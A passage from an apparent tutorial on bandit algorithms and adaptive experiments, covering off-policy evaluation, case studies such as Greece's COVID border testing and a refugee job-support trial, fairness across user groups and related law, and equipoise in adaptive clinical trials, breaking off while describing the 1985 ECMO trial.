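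The linear model helped more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, the version that shares weights between stories beat ε-greedy by 20%, compared with 13% for the separate bandits. Shared weights let the model use clicks on one story to improve its predictions for another, which helps when the stories change every hour and each gets few views.

No reader saw a story that LinUCB chose. All these numbers come from replaying the logged traffic.

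### Testing a new policy on logged data

The replay method works on any log in which the variant was chosen evenly at random. It goes through the log one user at a time and computes which variant the new policy would have chosen. If the user was shown that variant, the method keeps the event, counts its reward and uses it to update the policy. Otherwise it discards the event, because that user's response to the other variant is unknown.

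With K variants, the method keeps each event with probability 1/K, whatever the policy is, so evaluating a policy on T users takes a log of about K × T events. Li, Chu and colleagues proved that the kept events have the same distribution as live traffic would under the new policy, so the average reward is an unbiased estimate even for an algorithm that learns as it goes. The proof assumes that users are independent draws from an unchanging population, and returning customers and sale days violate that assumption.

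In the shop's first batch, 250 phone users saw B and made 35 purchases, and 250 desktop users saw A and made 30. These are the users who saw the variant that the policy "phones to B, desktops to A" would have chosen, so the policy's estimated purchase rate is 65/500, or 13%, compared with 12% for showing everyone B. Both policies show phone users B, so the 1-point gap comes entirely from desktop users, and its standard error is 1.4 points. To show with 80% power that desktop users do better on A, the shop needs 7,680 desktop users, the same number of visitors as in its original test, which means about 15,400 visitors in total.

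When the assignment probabilities vary, the shop uses inverse probability weighting, described in the last section, and sums only over matching users:

value of the policy = (1/N) × Σ r/e, over users who saw the variant that the policy would choose

Here e is the logged probability of showing that variant to that user at that moment. This is called off-policy evaluation. Like any inverse probability weighting, it can't use a log from a rule that picks one variant with certainty, as LinUCB does.

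Offline estimates of this kind can agree well with live tests. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the two on a dataset of more than a billion transactions. Adyen adopted the method because its A/B tests were slow, costly and often inconclusive. Offline forecasts can still be wide, and the company projected a benefit of between 9 and 54 million extra transactions over six months. Off-policy evaluation is sensibly used to discard weak policies before testing the rest live.

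The same reasoning can also be used to estimate, from a targeted policy's log, what random assignment would have achieved. In the summer of 2020 Greece had too few COVID-19 tests for all arriving travellers and used a bandit system called Eva to choose whom to test. Travellers filled in a form before arrival, from which Eva used only their country and region of origin, age and sex. It grouped travellers into types, estimated each type's infection rate from recent results, and divided the day's tests between types that looked risky and types it had little data on. Hamsa Bastani, Kimon Drakopoulos and colleagues, who built the system, estimated in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (2021) that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have.

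The team estimated that ratio with a model rather than a trial in which some border posts tested at random. They reweighted Eva's results to match the mix of all arrivals and calculated how many infections the same number of random tests would have found. Suppose 200 of 1,000 arrivals come from a region where 3% are infected and 800 from places where 0.5% are. If Eva uses 120 of its 200 tests on the first group and 80 on the second, it finds 4 infections on average. Random testing would find 2, so the ratio is 2. But 80 tests at a rate of 0.5% usually find no infections, so Eva's data provide little information about the travellers it tests least. If the second group's true rate were 1%, the ratio would be only about 1.6.

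### Why the bandit itself needs an A/B test

A plain bandit ends by choosing one page, so a company can treat it as an experiment, but a contextual bandit doesn't produce a single winner. *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* (Zhao and Schultzberg, January 2026) explains why Spotify treats contextual bandits as part of the product. Its example is a checkout button whose colour, text and layout depend on the visitor's basket, age and location. No single button is best for everyone, so the company tests whether the system that picks buttons beats a fixed button or the previous version of the system. To compare the system with a fixed button, it randomly assigns some users to each, as the Google thumbnail team did.

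Spotify also has practical reasons for building bandits with its machine-learning tools and measuring them with its experimentation tools. Its recommendation systems use many kinds of model, from regressions to neural networks, and need fast access to detailed data about each user.

Such a test can require a lot of traffic. If the shop's bandit found the ideal policy at once, it would convert 13% of visitors, against 12% for page B. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 34,300 visitors, split evenly between two groups, which is more than the shop will ever have. The shop can cut this to about 15,400 by fixing the policy and comparing only desktop visitors, because phone users see B in both groups. Fewer than 5,000 visitors would then remain to benefit from the result. For a business of this size, the extra 200 sales from personalisation are hard to verify and may not cover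 the cost of building the system.

If the bandit keeps learning during the test, it learns more slowly with half the traffic than it would with all of it, so the test tends to understate its eventual benefit. If the bandit also learns from the control group's results, the test measures a system with more data than its own users provide.

Amazon Payments used LinUCB to choose the content that customers saw while signing up for a payment product. Le Fil IA's *Améliorer la conversion à chaque étape du tunnel d'acquisition* (2026) summarises the account on the company's machine-learning blog. The team described each customer by behaviour, such as payment habits and transaction mix. In a seven-week A/B test, conversion at the end of the process rose by a high single-digit percentage relative to the existing version in one population of customers, but did not improve in another.

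Amazon's team blamed the null result on the content, not the model. A bandit can only choose among the variants it has, and if one of them is best for everybody, or all are equally good, matching variants to customers gains nothing. But a null result has other possible causes, such as features that don't predict what people like or too few customers to detect a small gain. A random sample of customers in that population would help separate these explanations by showing whether any variant did better with any group.

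The team chose a UCB rule partly because it is deterministic, so an auditor can reproduce and explain every decision. However, its logs don't support off-policy evaluation of other policies. A Thompson sampling system can provide much the same audit trail if it stores the probabilities and the random seed.

### Job help for refugees in Jordan

Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *An adaptive targeted field experiment*, used a targeted version of Thompson sampling to help people find work. In 2019 the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, offered support to 3,770 Syrian refugees and Jordanians looking for jobs. Each person received one of four packages:

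- a control package of 4 dinars (about $5.60) and a basic leaflet
- a cash grant of 65 dinars (about $92)
- detailed information and instruction about job interviews
- a "nudge" to keep searching, with a planning calendar, a video and optional text reminders.

The researchers divided people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, high school education and whether they had ever had a job. They assigned packages by tempered Thompson sampling, the mixture of Thompson sampling and even assignment described earlier, using each package's chance of being best for the person's group. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Quinn, Caria and colleagues, 2020), the project's working paper, reports an even share of 20%, so everyone had at least a 5% chance of getting each of the four packages. It also proves that a larger even share gives more precise estimates of the effects but worse outcomes for participants.

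Each group had only about 236 people, or 59 per package. Roughly 5% of people were in work after six weeks, so an employment rate estimated from 59 people has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, larger than most plausible effects of the packages. The team therefore used a hierarchical model, which estimates each group's rate as a weighted average of its own results and those of the other groups. The model gives more weight to a group's own results when the group is large or when groups clearly differ.

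Six weeks after the offer, none of the packages had a significant effect on average employment, but the team estimated that giving each group its best package raised employment by about 1 percentage point, or 20%. After four months, the cash grant had raised employment among the Syrians by 3.8 points, or 70%. The rule adapted only to employment at six weeks, before the benefit of cash had appeared, so it could not identify the most useful package.

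### The value of policy improvement

In October 2026 Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, reanalysed the Jordan data. They define the value of policy improvement as

θ* = max V(π) − V(q), taking the maximum over the policies π in a chosen set

V(π) is the average outcome if policy π chose every user's variant, and q is a baseline policy. A company can compare a confidence interval for θ* with the cost of personalisation. If even the upper end is below the cost, the project isn't worth doing.

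The improvement depends on the baseline. The shop's best policy converts 13%, which is 1 percentage point more than showing everyone B and 3 points more than showing everyone A. But 2 of those 3 points come from switching everyone to B, not from personalisation.

Analysts commonly overestimate θ* by using the same data to choose the best policy and to measure it. Suppose the shop's two pages are identical and each of the four groups sends 125 visitors to each page. If the shop picks the page that did better in each group and measures that policy on the same visitors, the policy will appear to beat random assignment by about 1.6 percentage points on average, although the true gain is zero. In simulations where some users responded equally to both treatments, Whitehouse and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the true value only 51–66% of the time. In a test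 on joke ratings that included two copies of the same joke, the intervals contained it only 2–10% of the time.

Their own method evaluates each policy on users whose data were not used to fit it. It fits the best policy to the early data, evaluates it on the next users with inverse probability weights, then refits on the larger dataset and repeats. Finally, it combines the evaluations, giving less weight to noisy ones. In the simulations with two treatments, its intervals had close to 95% coverage when assignment probabilities shrank slowly. Coverage dropped to about 77–82% when the exploration rate fell as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of users so far, so the method also becomes unreliable when a bandit exploits aggressively. The Jordan experiment, with its 5% floor on assignment probabilities, is well within the safe range.

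The table compares their estimates with those from the original Bayesian method, in percentage points of employment, with 95% intervals. The baseline is giving everyone the control package.

| People and time since the offer | Original method | Whitehouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, six weeks | 1.70 (0.07 to 3.33) | 0.26 (−1.98 to 2.51) |
| Everyone, two months | 4.42 (1.97 to 6.91) | 2.09 (−1.53 to 5.71) |
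| Everyone, four months | 2.73 (0.59 to 4.93) | −0.07 (−2.65 to 2.50) |
| Syrians, two months | 8.30 (4.08 to 12.61) | 7.12 (1.25 to 12.99) |
| Jordanians, two months | 1.83 (−0.92 to 4.72) | −1.76 (−6.14 to 2.62) |

The original method's six-week figure of 1.70 is higher than the gain of about 1 point Caria and colleagues report in their abstract. Whichever figure is used, the reanalysis finds less evidence of a gain at six weeks, and its intervals for the full population include zero at every date.

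The methods probably err in opposite directions. The original analysis assumes that each group has one best package. If several are equally good for a group, picking the one with the highest estimate can exaggerate the benefit. Whitehouse and colleagues measure policies fitted to only part of the data, which are worse than the best possible policy, so their estimates tend to be too low. They say that their results don't rule out a positive gain, and the six-week interval includes both 1 and 1.70 points. With 3,709 people in the released data, the experiment was too small to distinguish between those two values.

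The result for Syrians at two months is stronger, since both methods give a gain of 7 or 8 points with intervals that exclude zero. However, Whitehouse and colleagues examined six combinations of nationality and date, and their interval excludes zero only for this one. Cash was the most effective package for many of the groups at that date, and the baseline is the control package, so giving cash to every Syrian might account for much of the gain without any further targeting. To find out, the researchers would have to compare their policy with giving everyone cash.

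## Which users bear the cost of exploration

Regret adds up the losses of all users, so a bandit can lower the total while one group of users loses more than before.

### A minority that does better on the losing page

Suppose 90% of the shop's visitors convert at 10% on page A and 12% on page B, as before, while the other 10% convert at 12% on A and 8% on B. The smaller group might be people who magnify their screens and find B's layout hard to use. Over all visitors, A converts 10.2% and B converts 11.6%, so B is the better choice if everyone sees the same page.

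Of every 1,000 visitors, 900 belong to the majority and 100 to the minority. An even split loses 9 sales by showing A to 450 people in the majority and 2 sales by showing B to 50 people in the minority. A plain bandit that settles on B loses no sales in the majority and 4 in the minority. The total loss falls from 11 sales to 4, but the minority's loss doubles.

If the shop shows B to a share s of visitors in each group, it loses 18 × (1 − s) sales per 1,000 visitors in the majority and 4 × s in the minority. Any shift towards B saves 4.5 times as many sales in the majority as it loses in the minority, so a rule that maximises total sales ends up showing B to everyone. Regret against the best single page doesn't count the 4 sales lost in the minority.

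An analyst may not be able to detect the harm from the bandit's own data either. Suppose the bandit shows A to 10% of 20,000 visitors. About 200 people in the minority see A and 1,800 see B, so the estimate of the 4-point gap between A and B in this group has a standard error of 2.4 points. A 95% interval centred on the true gap runs from −0.7 to 8.7 points. The analyst would probably report no significant difference, although showing B to the minority has lost about 72 sales.

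### How long the smaller group waits for an answer

The shop could run a separate test for each group. With rates of 12% and 8%, the standard formula requires 882 people per page, or about 1,760 members of the minority. The majority's test needs 7,680 people because the gap between its rates is half as wide. Only one visitor in ten belongs to the minority, so the minority's test finishes after about 17,600 visitors, while the majority's finishes after about 8,500. Only about 240 members of the minority would remain to benefit from their test's result. The group would lose 35 sales during its test, only slightly fewer than the 40 it would lose under a permanent even split.

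Dropping the significance rule helps, as it did for the shop as a whole. If the shop shows each page to 200 members of the minority and keeps whichever sells more, it picks A in about 91% of runs and loses about 14 sales on average. Even this test is too long for a group that makes up 1% of visitors, because it would use 400 members and only 200 would ever arrive.

A model that shares information between groups learns faster when the groups are alike, but here it would learn more slowly about the minority. A hierarchical model like the one in the Jordan experiment would pull the minority's estimates towards the majority's, and so towards B, until it had enough data from the minority.

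### Early users and later users

A visitor's chance of seeing the worse version also depends on when they arrive. In the original example, where everyone does better on B, the fixed test gives each of the first 7,680 visitors a 50% chance of seeing A and later visitors no chance. Under Thompson sampling, by the earlier estimates, the chance falls from 50% in the first batch of 1,000 to about 16% in the third, 5% by visitor 7,680 and 2% at the end. The first 3,000 visitors are 15% of all visitors but more than half of those who see A. They are still better off on average than under the fixed test.

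*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, who would prefer the option that looks best now. By that measure, the shop's first visitors give up nothing, because neither page looks better yet. A visitor in the second batch who sees A gives something up, because B already leads by 2 points. Regular customers may make up this loss when they return to a better shop, but a patient treated only once cannot.

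A company that cares about early users can build this into its objective. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, treat each round as a different person and write m₁ to m_T for their expected rewards, calculated before the algorithm's random choices. They then score a rule by the generalised mean

M_p = ((m₁^p + m₂^p + … + m_T^p) / T)^(1/p)

When p = 1, the p-mean of users' expected rewards is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which economists call Nash social welfare, and as p approaches minus infinity, it approaches the expected reward of the worst-off user.

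Suppose only one of ten treatments works, and it works half the time. A trial assigns its first tenth of patients at random, so each has a 5% chance of success, and everyone afterwards gets the working treatment. The trial's score, the power mean of all patients' chances of success with exponent p, is 45.5% with p = 1, 39.7% in the limit at p = 0, 26.3% with p = −1 and 15.1% with p = −2. As p falls, the later patients' better chances make up for less of the early patients' poor ones. For the shop, p hardly matters because A converts nearly as well as B. Its fixed test scores 11.62% with p = 1 and 11.58% with p = −2.

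Sarkar and colleagues proved that under the strict versions, with k variants (at least eight) and T users, the best worst-case regret per user is of order √(k^max(1, q) / T), where q = −p, ignoring logarithmic factors. Protecting early users therefore leaves the rate unchanged up to q = 1. With ten variants and q = 2, it multiplies the worst-case regret by about 3, ignoring constants.

Their algorithm, UCB-HARE, reaches this rate by searching the variants in random order, giving more traffic to those early in the order, until it finds one with a clearly positive reward. It then pairs each risky trial with a use of that safe variant. Sarkar and colleagues tested it only on synthetic problems, and the theory assumes no variant does harm on average.

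### When one group's data help or harm another

In the 90/10 example, the minority loses because it needs a different page. Raghavan and colleagues asked whether a majority can harm a minority even when the same choice is best for both.

In one example, an app directs drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. The minority is the other 5%. Of these drivers, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and the rest can use either, so only one driver in 400 has a choice. The same bridge is better for all drivers.

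Suppose the app uses LinUCB. With the majority present, it has plenty of data on the top bridge, so its uncertainty bonus tends to send drivers with a choice over the bottom one. With the minority alone, it has more data on the bottom bridge and tends to send them over the top one. If the top bridge is better, the majority's presence raises the minority's regret from a constant to order √T, where T is the number of drivers. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence lowers the minority's regret by the same order. Raghavan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can get the smaller regret in both cases, because it cannot reliably tell them apart from the data.

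The theorem shows that such harm is possible, but the harm in the example is tiny. The bridges' success rates differ by 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers. With a million drivers, that is a tenth of a percentage point. Of those drivers, 2,500 have a choice of bridge, so the minority can lose at most 2.5 successful trips.

Baek and Farias (*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, 2021) object that the example works only because the gap shrinks as T grows. If the gap stays fixed, the majority's presence can only help the minority in the long run, when regret is measured relative to log T. They accept that harm can occur early on, and for a shop with 20,000 visitors that early period may last the whole test.

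Raghavan and colleagues found that the harm nearly disappears if the characteristics attached to each option vary randomly by a small amount from user to user. A greedy algorithm that updates in batches then learns enough without deliberate exploration. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret for the minority is no worse than that of any algorithm run on everyone or on the minority alone. But the shop can't rely on this result, because the proof assumes one set of weights for all options and the shop's linear model has a separate set for each page.

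Groups can also benefit from exploration done by others. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) compares a person who learns alone with a "free rider" who watches another person learn. The lone learner's regret must grow at least logarithmically over time. The free rider's regret can stay below a constant, provided the other person tries each option often enough, which standard algorithms such as UCB ensure. Under a similar condition, the free rider needs to see only the other person's choices, because a good learner ends up choosing the best option nearly every time.

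A company that launches every test in the same small country exposes only that country's users to the risks of testing, while all its other users benefit from the results. It can spread the risks by rotating the test country or drawing test users from everywhere.

Free riding works only if both parties want the same thing. If the shop's minority copied the majority, it would end up on B. Jung and colleagues also studied people with different tastes, under a linear model. In that setting, a free rider can do better than logarithmic regret only if it knows both the other people's characteristics and their results, and if those characteristics combine to resemble its own.

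### Sharing exploration by bargaining

Baek and Farias asked how groups that learn together should divide the burden of exploration. Suppose customers in country 1 can see pages P and Q, and those in country 2 can see P and R. The average rewards are 0 for P, 0.5 for Q and 0.7 for R, with a standard deviation of 1, so P is the worse choice in both countries. By the Lai–Robbins bound, country 1 must show P to about 2/0.5² × ln N = 8 ln N people to rule it out. Country 2 would need only 4.1 ln N because its gap is wider.

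If each country learned alone, country 1 would lose 0.5 × 8 ln N = 4 ln N and country 2 would lose 0.7 × 4.1 ln N ≈ 2.9 ln N. If they pool their data, 8 ln N visits to P are enough for both. Total loss is smallest when all those visits happen in country 1, where each loses 0.5 instead of 0.7. Country 1 then loses 4 ln N, the same as it would alone, and country 2 loses nothing.

A standard UCB rule produces this outcome by default. The optimistic estimate for P rises slowly while nobody sees P. It reaches Q's level first, so customers in country 1 see P again, and the new data lower the estimate before it reaches R's level. Baek and Farias proved that every rule with the lowest possible total regret behaves this way in the long run. The group whose best available option is the worst gains nothing from pooling data.

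Their alternative, based on John Nash's theory of bargaining, divides exploration so that the product of the groups' gains is as large as possible. A group's gain is the regret it avoids by not learning alone. If country 2 makes a share q of the visits to P, country 1 gains 4q ln N and country 2 gains (2.86 − 5.6q) ln N. The product is largest when q is about 26%. Country 1's regret then falls from 4 ln N to 3.0 ln N, country 2's rises from 0 to 1.4 ln N, and the total rises by 10%. In a simulation of this example with 3,000 users, the total rose by only 4.7%.

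Across random problems with 3 to 50 groups, the bargaining solution typically lost 1.5–7% of the total gain from pooling, but it lost 33–52% in a set of problems where one group had access to every option.

Baek and Farias also applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients whose doctors had already found the right dose, and calculated the long-run regret of learning to choose a low, medium or high dose. The table shows each regret divided by ln N.

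| Patients | Each group learns alone | Lowest total regret | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race group 1 | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race group 2 | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race group 3 | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

When pooling minimizes total regret, it cuts regret by more than 90% for groups 1 and 2 but by only 10% for group 3. Bargaining raises group 3's reduction to 31%, mostly by increasing group 2's regret, and total regret rises by 1%. These figures come from long-run theory and a fitted model of the rewards, so they don't show what would happen in a trial of a few hundred patients.

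Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead minimise the regret of whichever group loses most. In their model every group makes one choice per round and all groups see all the results. Their algorithm, Col-UCB, works in each round as follows:

1. List the options that might still be the best for some group, judging by their confidence intervals.
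2. Spread trials of those options across the groups so that the least-tried option gets as many as possible, while capping how much each group is expected to lose.
3. Give everyone else the option with the best average so far.

If G groups can all use the same K options, the worst-off group's regret over T rounds is of order √(KT/G), so sharing data among four groups roughly halves it. Sharing data doesn't help if the groups have no options in common. For any pattern of shared options, Col-UCB's guarantee is within a factor of about (ln T)² of the best possible. Unlike the bargaining results, this guarantee holds for tests of limited length.

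Neither approach solves the 90/10 problem. Blanchard and Goyal assume that each option has the same average reward in every group. In the shop, the majority's results don't help predict what the minority prefers, so the groups have no shared exploration to divide between them, and the minority needs its own page.

### Fairness rules and what they cost

Many fairness rules for bandits protect the options rather than the users. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, use the example of a lender who picks one applicant to fund in each round. There the options are people, and selection is the benefit. They consider two rules:

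- **Equal selection:** each group has the same chance of providing the chosen person.
- **Proportional selection:** each group's chance matches its share of the applicants.

Suppose the shop had 100 discount vouchers for 1,000 customers, 100 in the minority group and 900 in the majority. Equal selection would give 50 vouchers to each group, so a minority customer would have a 50% chance of getting one and a majority customer a 5.6% chance. Proportional selection would give everyone a 10% chance.

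The simplest way to enforce equal selection is to choose the group by coin flip and then the best applicant within it. Schumann and colleagues point out that this rule's regret grows linearly. If the best applicant in one group always repays $10 more than the best in the other, the lender loses an average of $5 every round. Their own algorithm assumes that the recorded rewards are biased against one group and that the groups' true average rewards are equal, so it learns a correction from the difference between the recorded averages. If the true averages differ, the correction introduces a new bias.

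Joseph and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a bandit should never give a worse option a higher chance of being chosen than a better one. Because it is unclear at first which option is better, the algorithm has to treat options equally while their confidence intervals overlap. To follow this rule, the shop would have to split each group evenly until the intervals for the two pages separated. In a typical run, that would take about 3,760 people per page in the majority and 860 in the minority. The shop would lose about 110 sales, half as many as with a permanent even split over 20,000 visitors, and more if the intervals had to stay valid under constant checking. Thompson sampling breaks the rule whenever it sends more visitors to a page that is only probably better.

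*Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Labille and colleagues, 2020) presents Fair-LinUCB, an algorithm that aims for equal average rewards across groups of users. It tracks which group has done better so far, then raises the LinUCB score of variants that favour the other group and lowers the score of variants that widen the gap. Its regret bound grows at the same rate as LinUCB's but has a larger constant. The fairness adjustment shrinks as the confidence intervals narrow, and the regret theorem doesn't guarantee that the gap closes.

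Huang and colleagues tested Fair-LinUCB by recommending videos to simulated students, who learned more from speakers of their own gender. When 70 of 100 videos had female speakers, LinUCB gave male students an average reward of 0.802 and female students 0.839, while Fair-LinUCB gave both 0.819. With a balanced set of videos, LinUCB gave male students 0.824 and female students 0.812. Fair-LinUCB gave both 0.709, which was worse for both groups, including the one it was meant to help. Huang and colleagues note that a different setting of Fair-LinUCB might have done better with the balanced set.

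A minimum share for each treatment can apply to the whole population or to every subgroup. *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Cuellar and colleagues, 2019) applies it only to the whole population. In its simulations, one treatment was better in 90% of cases and the other in the remaining 10%. The minimum share reduced performance only above 10%, because below that level, giving each case its better treatment already satisfied the minimum.

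In *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require the minimum within each subgroup and run the experiment until they can identify the best treatment for every subgroup. They prove that a minimum of f multiplies the number of users needed by at most 1/f, so a 10% minimum could in theory require up to ten times as many. In a simulation with ten treatments, ten subgroups and a 1% minimum, their design needed 170 users, compared with 115 for a similar design without a minimum.

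Their accuracy guarantee weights each subgroup's error by its size. With a 5% limit and the shop's 90/10 mix, a design could choose the minority's page by coin flip and still meet the limit, as long as it never made a mistake about the majority. A company that wants a reliable answer for the minority needs a separate limit for that group.

The table applies these rules to the 90/10 example after learning is complete. It shows sales lost per 1,000 visitors, compared with giving each group its better page.

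| Rule | Majority shown B | Minority shown B | Lost in majority | Lost in minority | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group sees its better page | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each page reaches at least 20% of all visitors | 89% | 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Both groups have the same chance of seeing B | 100% | 100% | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Each page reaches at least 20% of each group | 80% | 20% | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
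| Even split | 50% | 50% | 9.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Both groups convert equally, without using group membership | 33% | 33% | 12.0 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

Giving both groups the same chance of seeing B produces the most unequal results, with 12% conversion in one group and 8% in the other. Equalizing conversion without using group membership loses more sales than an even split. If the shop can use group membership, showing each group its better page gives both 12% conversion. This satisfies the equal-reward rule and Joseph's rule but breaks the same-chance rule and both 20% floors.

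Equal conversion is a poor goal when the groups have different baseline rates. Suppose the minority converted at 9% on A and 5% on B. Giving the majority its worse page would lose 18 sales per 1,000 visitors without helping the minority, and the majority would still convert at 10%. Comparing each group's conversion rate with the rate on its own best page avoids this problem.

*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires similar users to have similar chances of seeing B. If two users' characteristics differ by a distance D, their probabilities of seeing B may differ by at most L × D, where L is a constant the company picks. The rule stops a bandit from giving two loan applicants with almost identical finances very different chances of approval.

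The number of sales lost depends on L, which limits how much the chance of seeing B can change per unit of score. Suppose visitors' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and B's advantage rises steadily from −4 percentage points at 0 to +4 at 1. With L = 5, the chance of seeing B can rise from 0 to 100% between scores of 0.4 and 0.6, and the shop loses about 3 sales per 20,000 visitors compared with showing everyone the better version for them. With L = 1, the rise takes the whole range of scores, and the shop loses about 67.

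Learning such a policy is also slower when users have many characteristics. Xue and colleagues proved that with d characteristics, where d is at least 4, regret relative to the best fair policy must grow with traffic T roughly as T^((d−2)/(d−1)), compared with √T for ordinary linear bandits. With ten characteristics the exponent is 8/9, so the regret is almost proportional to traffic.

### Protected attributes as covariates

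If the shop's minority differed from the majority by age or disability, the shop would have to decide whether the bandit may use that attribute. Without it, or something closely related to it, the bandit settles on B and the minority loses about 80 sales over 20,000 visitors.

Removing a protected attribute doesn't reliably produce equal results. When Huang and colleagues ran LinUCB without gender or any user characteristic correlated with it above 0.3, the gap between male and female students fell from 0.037 to 0.035. The bias can also lie in the reward. Gan and colleagues cite a healthcare algorithm that used cost to represent medical need, so at the same risk score, Black patients were sicker than white patients.

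However, there are good reasons to leave such attributes out. A group average is a poor guide to an individual's preference, and many older customers may prefer B. Estimates for small groups are noisy, so a bandit can assign a whole group the worse page by chance, just as the 200-per-page test picks the worse page in about 9% of runs. The same code that picks a layout can also pick a price or a credit limit, where treating people differently by race or sex can be illegal.

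The shop can often use the reason for the difference instead of age. If B works badly for people who magnify their screens, the browser's zoom level predicts the problem better and also covers younger people who use magnification.

The law depends on the product and the country. US federal law forbids discrimination in housing, credit and jobs, as Schumann and colleagues note. The main statutes are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A lender whose bandit used an applicant's sex to choose loan terms could face a claim under the credit act.

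Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers businesses that serve the public, including ordinary shops. It restricts treating people differently because of characteristics such as race and sex, and it can also apply to a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification. It requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so a business may need to offer page A to customers whose disability makes B hard to use.

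Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans the processing of data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The ban does not cover age or sex. It does cover data collected only to check for unfairness, so a company may be unable to measure a gap between groups that it wants to close.

Some rules also restrict the use of ordinary behavioural data. Xue and colleagues cite Chinese regulations that prohibit recommendation algorithms from setting unreasonably different prices based on customers' preferences and past transactions. A contextual bandit that chose discounts based on purchase history could be subject to these regulations.

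Before the test, the shop should sort the attributes it is considering into those the bandit may use, those the shop may keep only for checking results, and those it may not hold at all.

### Figures to ask for in each group

An overall conversion rate can hide all of these problems, so a reviewer should ask for the following figures for each group that matters. The groups should be chosen before the test starts. If no group differs, checking ten of them at the 5% level still produces at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

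- **Exposure.** The number of people who saw each variant, by batch. This shows whether one group did most of the early exploring.
- **Conversion on each variant, with its interval.** The analyst should use the weighted or batch-wise methods described earlier within each group too.
- **Loss per member against the group's own best variant.** In the 90/10 example, showing everyone B loses 4 sales per 100 members of the minority and none in the majority. Totals hide this because the minority is small.
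- **Loss if the group had learned alone.** Baek and Farias's warfarin table is a good model. It shows whether pooling helped a group or only used its data for the benefit of others.
- **The smallest difference the test could detect.** In the earlier example, where 200 members of the minority saw A and 1,800 saw B, the test had 80% power only for gaps of about 7 points, so a finding of "no significant difference" would mean very little.
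- **The chance of choosing the wrong variant for that group.** The analyst can estimate this by simulating the whole procedure with plausible rates for each group. An average weighted by group size is not a substitute.

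## Consent and duty of care when a product experiments on its users

The ethical case for adaptive allocation is that fewer people get the worse option. On the shop's checkout page this saves a few sales, but in a trial for a deadly illness it could save lives.

The saving holds on average but not in every trial. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes simulations by Thall and colleagues of two-treatment trials with up to 200 patients, in which Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one. Other adaptive rules are less likely to do this, usually because they shift the assignment probabilities less.

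### Equipoise

Doctors owe each patient the treatment they believe is best, so choosing one at random needs a justification. The usual justification is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. The older form, now called theoretical equipoise, requires the individual investigator to be uncertain. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that this was too narrow, since most investigators have a hunch. He proposed clinical equipoise, which requires only honest disagreement among experts.

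Critics say that shifting the odds of assignment during a trial amounts to admitting that equipoise no longer holds. Once 84% of patients are being assigned to one treatment, the other 16% are getting one that is probably worse, judging by the trial's own results. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that even looking at the first patients' results may violate clinical equipoise.

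*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* argues that the allocation odds don't record any one doctor's belief, and that experts can honestly disagree without dividing 50 to 50. A stricter reading of equipoise would rule out fixed trials too. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) takes equipoise to imply a 50% chance that the new treatment is better. With flat priors, a single success on that treatment raises the chance to 67%, whatever the allocation rule. A fixed trial collects the same kind of evidence as an adaptive one, but usually only a monitoring committee sees it while the trial is running.

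If the evidence in an adaptive trial is strong enough to move most patients to one treatment, it is still hard to explain to the remaining few why they should get the other. If the evidence is weaker, researchers would learn more from an even split. The best answer is that the remaining few are there for the benefit of later patients. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) points out that clinical equipoise also requires a trial to be designed to resolve the uncertainty, which it can't do without patients on both treatments. Adaptive allocation therefore reduces the conflict between present and future patients without removing it.

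### The 1985 ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, which lets failing lungs rest. By the early 1980s Robert Bartlett's group at the University of Michigan had used it on dozens of newborns whom doctors expected to die, and more than half had survived. The group felt obliged to run a randomised trial but was reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from every second infant. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, describe their compromise, a rule called randomised play-the-winner. It works like drawing balls from an urn:

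1. Start with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care, which meant a ventilator and drugs.
2. For each infant, draw a ball at random, give that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the infant survives, add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, add a ball for the other one.
4. Once the urn has gained ten balls of one type, stop randomising and give everyone that treatment.

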